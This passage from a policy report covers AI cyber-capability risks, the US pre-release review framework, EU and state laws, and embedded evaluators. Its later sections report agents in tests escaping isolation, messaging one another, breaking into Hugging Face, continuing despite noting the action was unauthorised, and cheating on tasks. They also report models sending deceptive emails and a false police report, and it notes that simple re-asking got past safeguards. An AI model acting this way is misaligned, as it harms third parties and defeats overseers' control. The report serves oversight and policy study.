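This was a small group, and its members did not need the resources of a state. Project Glasswing was also at its smallest then, with about 50 organisations. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 78 per cent with 150. Expanding a programme to protect more defenders therefore makes a leak more likely, even if every new member is as careful as the first.

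Unauthorised access does less lasting damage than a public release because the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account once it notices. The intruders keep any exploits and details of flaws they have already obtained, but they cannot ask the model for more. OpenAI's hardware security keys make stolen passwords less useful but do little against a customer who secretly resells access, since that customer can log in properly and pass on the results.

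### Theft, copying and failed safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer discovers the theft. A theft is as permanent as an open-weight release, but at first only the thief benefits. Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, so theft is mainly useful to states and well-funded groups. Good security at the developer can slow them down, but it can't prevent a rival from building a similar model independently.

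A developer can copy a stronger model without its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance, but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That would fit the model's pattern of scores, but a model trained without distillation could also do badly on the hardest tasks.

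Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the memorandum was already out of date, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If distillation does work well, restricting a model has the extra benefit of preventing outsiders from collecting its answers. Anthropic's filters on the public Fable 5 also look for distillation attempts.

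Safeguards can fail while access controls work as intended. A reported failure of this kind prompted the US directive of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The severity of a failure depends on what it gives an attacker that was not already available. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easily others could discover the same weakness. A failure scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expertise. As open-weight models improve, the same failure would get a lower score.

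Safeguards still vary widely in quality. Fasano and colleagues got past those of GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and it may know its own weak points too well to be the best judge of them. But the result for GLM-5.3 is plausible, because AISI met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, it complied after AISI asked again a few times.

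### Options for open-weight releases

Z.ai tried a form of controlled release for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

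A two-week delay is enough to find some flaws but not to protect many systems. If half of the remaining exposed systems install a patch every 60 days, only 15 per cent would have it after two weeks, even if the patch was ready on the first day. A delay of several months would protect more systems, but a company that waited that long might lose customers to a competitor that did not wait.

Developers or governments could also require thorough tests before a model is released. Riegler and colleagues think this is especially important for open weights, because the developer can't control the model after release. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, but neither could order a Chinese company to wait. Tests can also miss abilities that only a later harness brings out.

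Default safeguards are easy to include and may deter attackers who lack the skill or patience to remove them. They offer little protection against more capable or persistent attackers, since people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. Developers could instead try to keep models from learning to hack during training, but this would be hard without making them worse at ordinary programming, if Anthropic is right that the two abilities improve together.

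Some people want the United States to ban Chinese models, partly because the models might contain backdoors. A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that this risk is real. But it argues that a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models had refused to help, and that criminals and foreign states would ignore the ban.

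Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* makes the broader objection that blocking these abilities also blocks security research and so gives attackers an advantage. Open weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model and rely on it not to change. Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small hospitals as well as criminals who want to try hundreds of targets.

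Giving defenders a longer period of early access looks like the most useful of these options, because the patches they write still work after attackers have removed the safeguards, but it depends on the developer agreeing to delay wider release.

| Channel | How fast it works | Attackers it serves most | What could slow it | Main objection or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | About three weeks in the case of GPT-5.5 | Those who can get past the rival's safeguards or customer checks | Similar access rules at every developer | One developer that refuses is enough to undermine them |
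| Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months behind closed models | All kinds, including opportunists | Early access for defenders before the weights come out | Two weeks is too short, and longer delays cost the developer customers |
| | | | Independent tests before release | Testers may lack the power to stop a release and can miss abilities |
| | | | Default safeguards | Anyone with the weights can try to remove them |
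| | | | Leaving hacking ability out in training | Ordinary programming may suffer |
| | | | A ban on using foreign models | Defenders obey it and attackers do not |
| Better harnesses | Days of searching once the harness exists | Skilled, well-funded groups; others once someone publishes the harness | Testing models with the best available harness before release | Nobody can recall published software |
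| Unauthorised access | Within a day in the case of Mythos Preview | Small groups with stolen or shared access | Fewer users, stronger logins and monitoring | Fewer defenders get access |
| Theft of weights | Unpredictable | States and well-funded groups | Stronger security at the developer | It has no effect on independent development |
| Distillation | Depends on how many answers the copier can collect | Competing developers, then anyone who can use their models | Restricted access and filters that detect copying | Public models have to answer questions |
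| Failed safeguards | As soon as someone finds a weakness | Anyone who learns of it, until the developer fixes it | Continuous testing and repair | Stricter filters also block defenders |

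## United States government review before release

A government can also gain time for repairs by examining a model before the developer gives it to anyone else. The United States created a procedure for this with Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and this one places no duties on AI companies.

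### The procedure in the order

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a company may start the process by asking the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials then test the model against a classified benchmark that covers only hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

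The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The director must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks. CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of frontier models, has no named role. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only advises on the design of the process.

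If the model passes the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners' early access, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access and no minimum for the government's, so a government review could take a single day.

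The order does not let officials block a model's release. Even if they found that a model could break into a bank, the developer could still release it. Section 3, which sets up the review, ends by stating that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### From 90 days to 30

Earlier drafts of the executive order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump said he cancelled the signing of the May draft because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

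A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes the 30-day period as a compromise between two factions in the administration. One worried that advanced models would greatly accelerate cyberattacks and wanted officials to see the models first. The other feared that safety reviews would turn into regulation and hold back American companies.

Outside the administration, critics worried more about how officials might use a review than about how long it would take. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned that a company waiting for approval to sell its product is in a weak position to refuse demands. It said the first demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the order's provision on choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization"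 against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

Cutting the period to 30 days does not answer Londoño's objection, because officials can favour one company over another in 30 days as easily as in 90. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House denies that the administration is "picking winners and losers". But the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so outsiders have no standard by which to check the choices.

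The shorter period does leave more time for defenders outside government. If attackers have a comparable model 120 days after a developer finishes its own, a 90-day review would give the trusted partners a head start of 30 days, and a 30-day review would give them 90. If patches were ready on the partners' first day and half of the remaining exposed systems installed them every 60 days, 71 per cent of systems would still be exposed when attackers got their model under the 90-day review, compared with 35 per cent under the 30-day review. The government could make up for some of the lost time by finding flaws during its review and reporting them through the clearinghouse that the order creates, but the order does not require this.

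### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said they met the deadline. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The White House did not publish it.

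Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and submitted models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

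The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model while the government examined it. This would be a significant burden for a company that uses its models to write its code.

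Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Reviewers then test nearly the same model that customers will get, but a developer that has already planned its launch has little time to fix the problems they find. Late reviews also miss models that companies use internally but don't plan to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls these "undisclosed models" a loophole in the June policies. The attack on Hugging Face in July came mainly from a model of this kind.

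GPT-6 Astra is the first model publicly known to have gone through the process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted it for review and that the process was "productive". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the meeting on the framework, so the review probably took less than 30 days unless it began before the companies had seen the final rules. Altman's statement does not establish whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result of the review. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.

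### Open-weight models

The order applies to "AI models" in general, but the framework excludes open-weight models. According to Axios's sources, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Even American companies that publish weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The framework leaves out the releases that most need review beforehand, because nobody can recall them, and the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Formally including the Chinese models would have changed little. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese model families. Another source said companies submit their models to stay in the government's "good graces".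 Chinese companies have no such reason to take part.

Smaller American developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review that their larger competitors face, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, even though the review does not certify that a model is safe.

### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer can legally ignore the procedure, but the events of June suggest that a large American company would hesitate to do so. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone but instead released it only to a small group of partners. Altman wrote that this was "at the request of the US government", and OpenAI told officials who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire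 to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Approval for a broad launch came on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a progressive think tank with many reasons to distrust the administration, but some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument on the day GPT-5.6 launched, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime".

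The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence for their view, since OpenAI changed a release it had already planned. The government's request also went further than the order, which covers early access for officials and partners but gives the government no say over when a model is released to the public. But the pressure in June was brief. Anthropic's models were available again within 18 days, and OpenAI had approval within 12. Both episodes also happened before the framework was finished, so they show what officials were willing to do without settled rules, but not how a company that refused a review today would fare.

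An analysis in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, it argues, courts would quickly stop the government from running such a system. A developer may not want to rely on the courts, because its product would be off the market while it fought the case, and because the June directive against Anthropic did use an existing power, export control.

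In a letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it does not. They also asked whether a company can present technical evidence, get a decision by a fixed date and appeal. The order does not provide for any of this.

Voluntary review does not bind developers outside the government's influence, and it leaves companies within that influence with few protections against informal pressure. A law could define officials' power to delay a release and give companies the right to challenge a delay in court.

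### CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute

The NSA-led review added to existing arrangements with two civilian testers, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after public release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both institutes depend on developers' consent for early access, and neither has the power to demand a model or stop a release.

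Government testers see more of a model than an ordinary customer does. In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both already released, with important cyber safeguards switched off and with access to the internet. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

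A reviewer with a dangerous model can cause harm by accident, which is a reason to take the framework's security rules seriously and to have few reviewers, each with good containment. AISI told the public what had gone wrong, but companies have no assurance that they would learn of a similar accident in a classified review.

| | NSA-led review | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Hacking and other abilities, including those of Chinese open-weight models | Hacking and other abilities, often with safeguards switched off |
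| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| How it gets a model | The developer volunteers a closed model | Agreements with developers; anyone can download open weights | Agreements with developers; anyone can download open weights |
| Can it stop a release? | The order gives it no such power | No | No |
| Does it publish results? | It has no duty to | Some of them | Some of them |

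Both civilian institutes can test a published model without its developer's help, which the framework does not attempt. Their results for Kimi K3 could not delay its release, but defenders can use such a warning to estimate how much time they may have.

The American framework could also affect AISI's access to models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unsettled whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it is not publicly known whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If AISI had to wait for the trusted partners' stage, it would get access up to 30 days after the NSA. However, Altman said that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improve.

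### What has to stay secret

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Another 26 organisations signed the letter, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the review works. CBS News reported around the same time that the White House had not indicated when it might publish anything.

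There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on known tests, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American intelligence considers decisive. But these reasons do not apply to the rules on who must be consulted, how long a review lasts, who may become a trusted partner or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simple criterion so that developers can tell in advance whether the review applies to them. The criterion would be based on computing power or capability and updated over time. AISI already does something similar, publishing enough about its cyber ranges for others to judge the results but not enough to copy the tests.

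At present, only the largest companies know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around it and suggest partners that suit its business, while a smaller competitor may not learn that its model qualifies until an official contacts it.

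Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other party's. There is no evidence that anyone has planned this, but if it happened, the excluded party would have no list of partners to consult and no published criteria to cite.

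### The NSA as reviewer and user

The NSA is a strong candidate to review models before release. Its staff know what it takes to break into a well-defended network, and they can compare a model with the methods of foreign intelligence services, which CAISI may not be able to discuss with its civilian partners. The NSA also has its own government systems to protect.

However, the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and its director has traditionally led US Cyber Command, the part of the military that carries out cyberattacks. Using AI for cyberattacks would fit the administration's declared policy. The White House fact sheet on the order refers to a March 2026 national strategy that aims to make the most of American cyber capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions".

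Reviewing models before release gives the NSA a conflict of interest. A zero-day is useful for spying only until the software's maker fixes it. For up to 30 days, the NSA may have a model that finds such flaws faster than any tool available to those who could fix them. The agency could report the flaws it finds or keep some for later operations. It might also prefer a slow release, since every partner with the same model is likely to find and fix some of the same flaws.

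The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The order does not specify whether flaws found during a review go through this process. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a submitted model, but leaves those limits to the framework. OpenAI's published terms for government customers forbid offensive operations, but they cover a product that agencies apply to use and may not cover a review before release.

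Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA uses submitted models in its own operations. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in an interview in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that "we wouldn't know" if governments were using harmful capabilities that companies had built or tested.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has proposed a law on frontier models, wants to put a civilian agency in charge so that Congress and the public can question it. OpenAI has also proposed a stronger CAISI as the government's leading evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI may prefer CAISI because it knows the agency and because CAISI cannot block its products. Even so, much of the conflict of interest would be removed if an agency with no hacking operations of its own decided which models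 to designate and reported the flaws it found. The NSA could still design the hardest tests and advise on the results.

### Changes since October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Clayton took over the informal title of AI czar from the venture capitalist David Sacks, who still advises Trump. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

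Clayton said the Force would have 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what the government should do, so its report is due in February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the Force's charter calls for recommendations under existing authorities, so the Force cannot give itself a new power to block models. Stan (2026) reported on 16 October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the Force had told AI companies to report incidents.

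On the same day, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI wrote them with the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISI's own name has been extended to include "Super Intelligence". In December, the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. These steps concern how companies supervise their own models and do not change the review procedure. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner.

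By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for a law on frontier models, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

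Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto any bill that imposed it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to get through the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted together they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as requiring incidents to be reported to Congress. Lawmakers would then learn when a model had caused trouble, but no one would gain the power to block a model's release.

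## Developers' internal testing and the legal duties that reach it

A power to block releases would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that was mainly responsible. Customer checks, access tiers and the review under Executive Order 14409 all come after the developer has trained and used a model and tested its hacking ability.

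### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May. During training runs for new research models, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. On 26 May, one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a failure of the same server in early July did not realise what it meant. They repaired the server, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

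OpenAI ran the tests on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced safeguards. Agents that could not solve their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 9 and 13 July they got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then into Hugging Face. There they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

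Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks after the first unauthorised use of the internet. It then quarantined the research model's weights, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also put more computing power into monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

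Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the intrusions to a configuration mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave the models a real internet connection in what should have been a simulation.

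In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had visited several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but said they had read only public information. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had in July sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

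On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had lost control of AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Across all the companies, the targets included Hugging Face, other businesses, and European, Australian and American websites. Her list also included independent testers such as AISI, which had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own tests in July.

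### Poor isolation or models exceeding their instructions

One explanation is that the operators failed to isolate their tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. In Anthropic's three cases, the testers had left open a connection they believed was closed. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Reuters that the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own.

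OpenAI's records are hard to reconcile with Ferguson's account. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and that attacking it was arguably unauthorised, but continued. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring also checked their method, so they kept attacking for days without any effect on their scores. Earlier training had rewarded some similar cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the behaviour more likely.

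Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but a model can exceed its instructions without meaning harm. Poor isolation explains much of what happened in Anthropic's three cases. At OpenAI, the models also worked to get around the isolation, and pressure to finish seemingly impossible tasks made this worse. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

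Better isolation would help under either explanation. But if training makes a model more likely to look for ways out, the isolation has to withstand a skilled attacker in every test, including those unrelated to hacking. Legal duties that begin at release, or even at the final round of safety tests, would then begin too late.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission includes cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

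These duties took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can now demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. It can also order corrective measures and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

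It is disputed whether the Act covers a model still being tested. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think this exemption covers the developers' tests. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

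The exemption looks strongest for OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because if OpenAI offers that model in the EU, it has Article 55 duties for the model wherever it runs. The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events before its powers began.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. The Office can consult a panel of independent scientists, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

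The Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were insufficient. It sent each company two requests for information and received their answers on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

### State laws in the United States

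California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was in force throughout these incidents, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

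The Hugging Face break-in may not have met the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception and how much the risk had increased.

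New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state's deadline would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI went public two days after its monitoring alert, within both limits. It lost most of the eight weeks because nobody recognised the early signs as an incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not help with that. A duty to monitor tests, or to report any escape, even a harmless one, would have been more useful.

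### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord. It has four layers: the company's own controls, an internal oversight team, an external evaluator and a committee of the board. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. That promise is broad enough to include models the companies use internally.

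The second layer might have helped most at OpenAI. If the team that saw the unauthorised activity in May had reported to a group with the authority to stop training, OpenAI might have contained the agents before they reached anyone else. An outside evaluator would need to be on site and looking at the right records to notice such activity, and a board committee would probably hear about it much later.

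Companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). However, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring its commitments.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further than the Accord. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In principle, these evaluators can see how a developer trains and uses a model long before the developer plans a release.

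By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

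OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports. It may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

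The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and pays one of them, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's position seems stronger, because it can publish criticism of Anthropic's redactions.

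At OpenAI, the problem may be that employees don't feel free to talk. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said publicly they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on staff to tell them where to look would learn less.

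### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry over possible harm to consumers. Its inquiry includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November, it had announced no formal action against either company.

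This inquiry can reach internal testing because the FTC is asking for records of what happened. But the agency's authority concerns unfair and deceptive practices, and Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a misled customer. Such investigations can end in civil penalties, and Anthropic warned investors that this one could also force it to change the design of its models.

Criminal law is less likely to apply. Computer-crime laws generally depend on a person's intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

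| | Covers internal use? | Who checks | Penalty | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed for models under test | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission reviewing the companies' answers; formal proceedings planned |
| California's frontier law | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
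| New York's RAISE Act | Largely follows California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Broad enough to include it | The company and an evaluator it chooses | None | Signed by six companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the agreed access | METR and others | None; critical findings may become public | Working at Anthropic; first agreements signed at OpenAI |
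| FTC inquiry | Where it bears on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC staff | Civil penalties possible | No formal action announced as of early November |

### Binding duties and their costs

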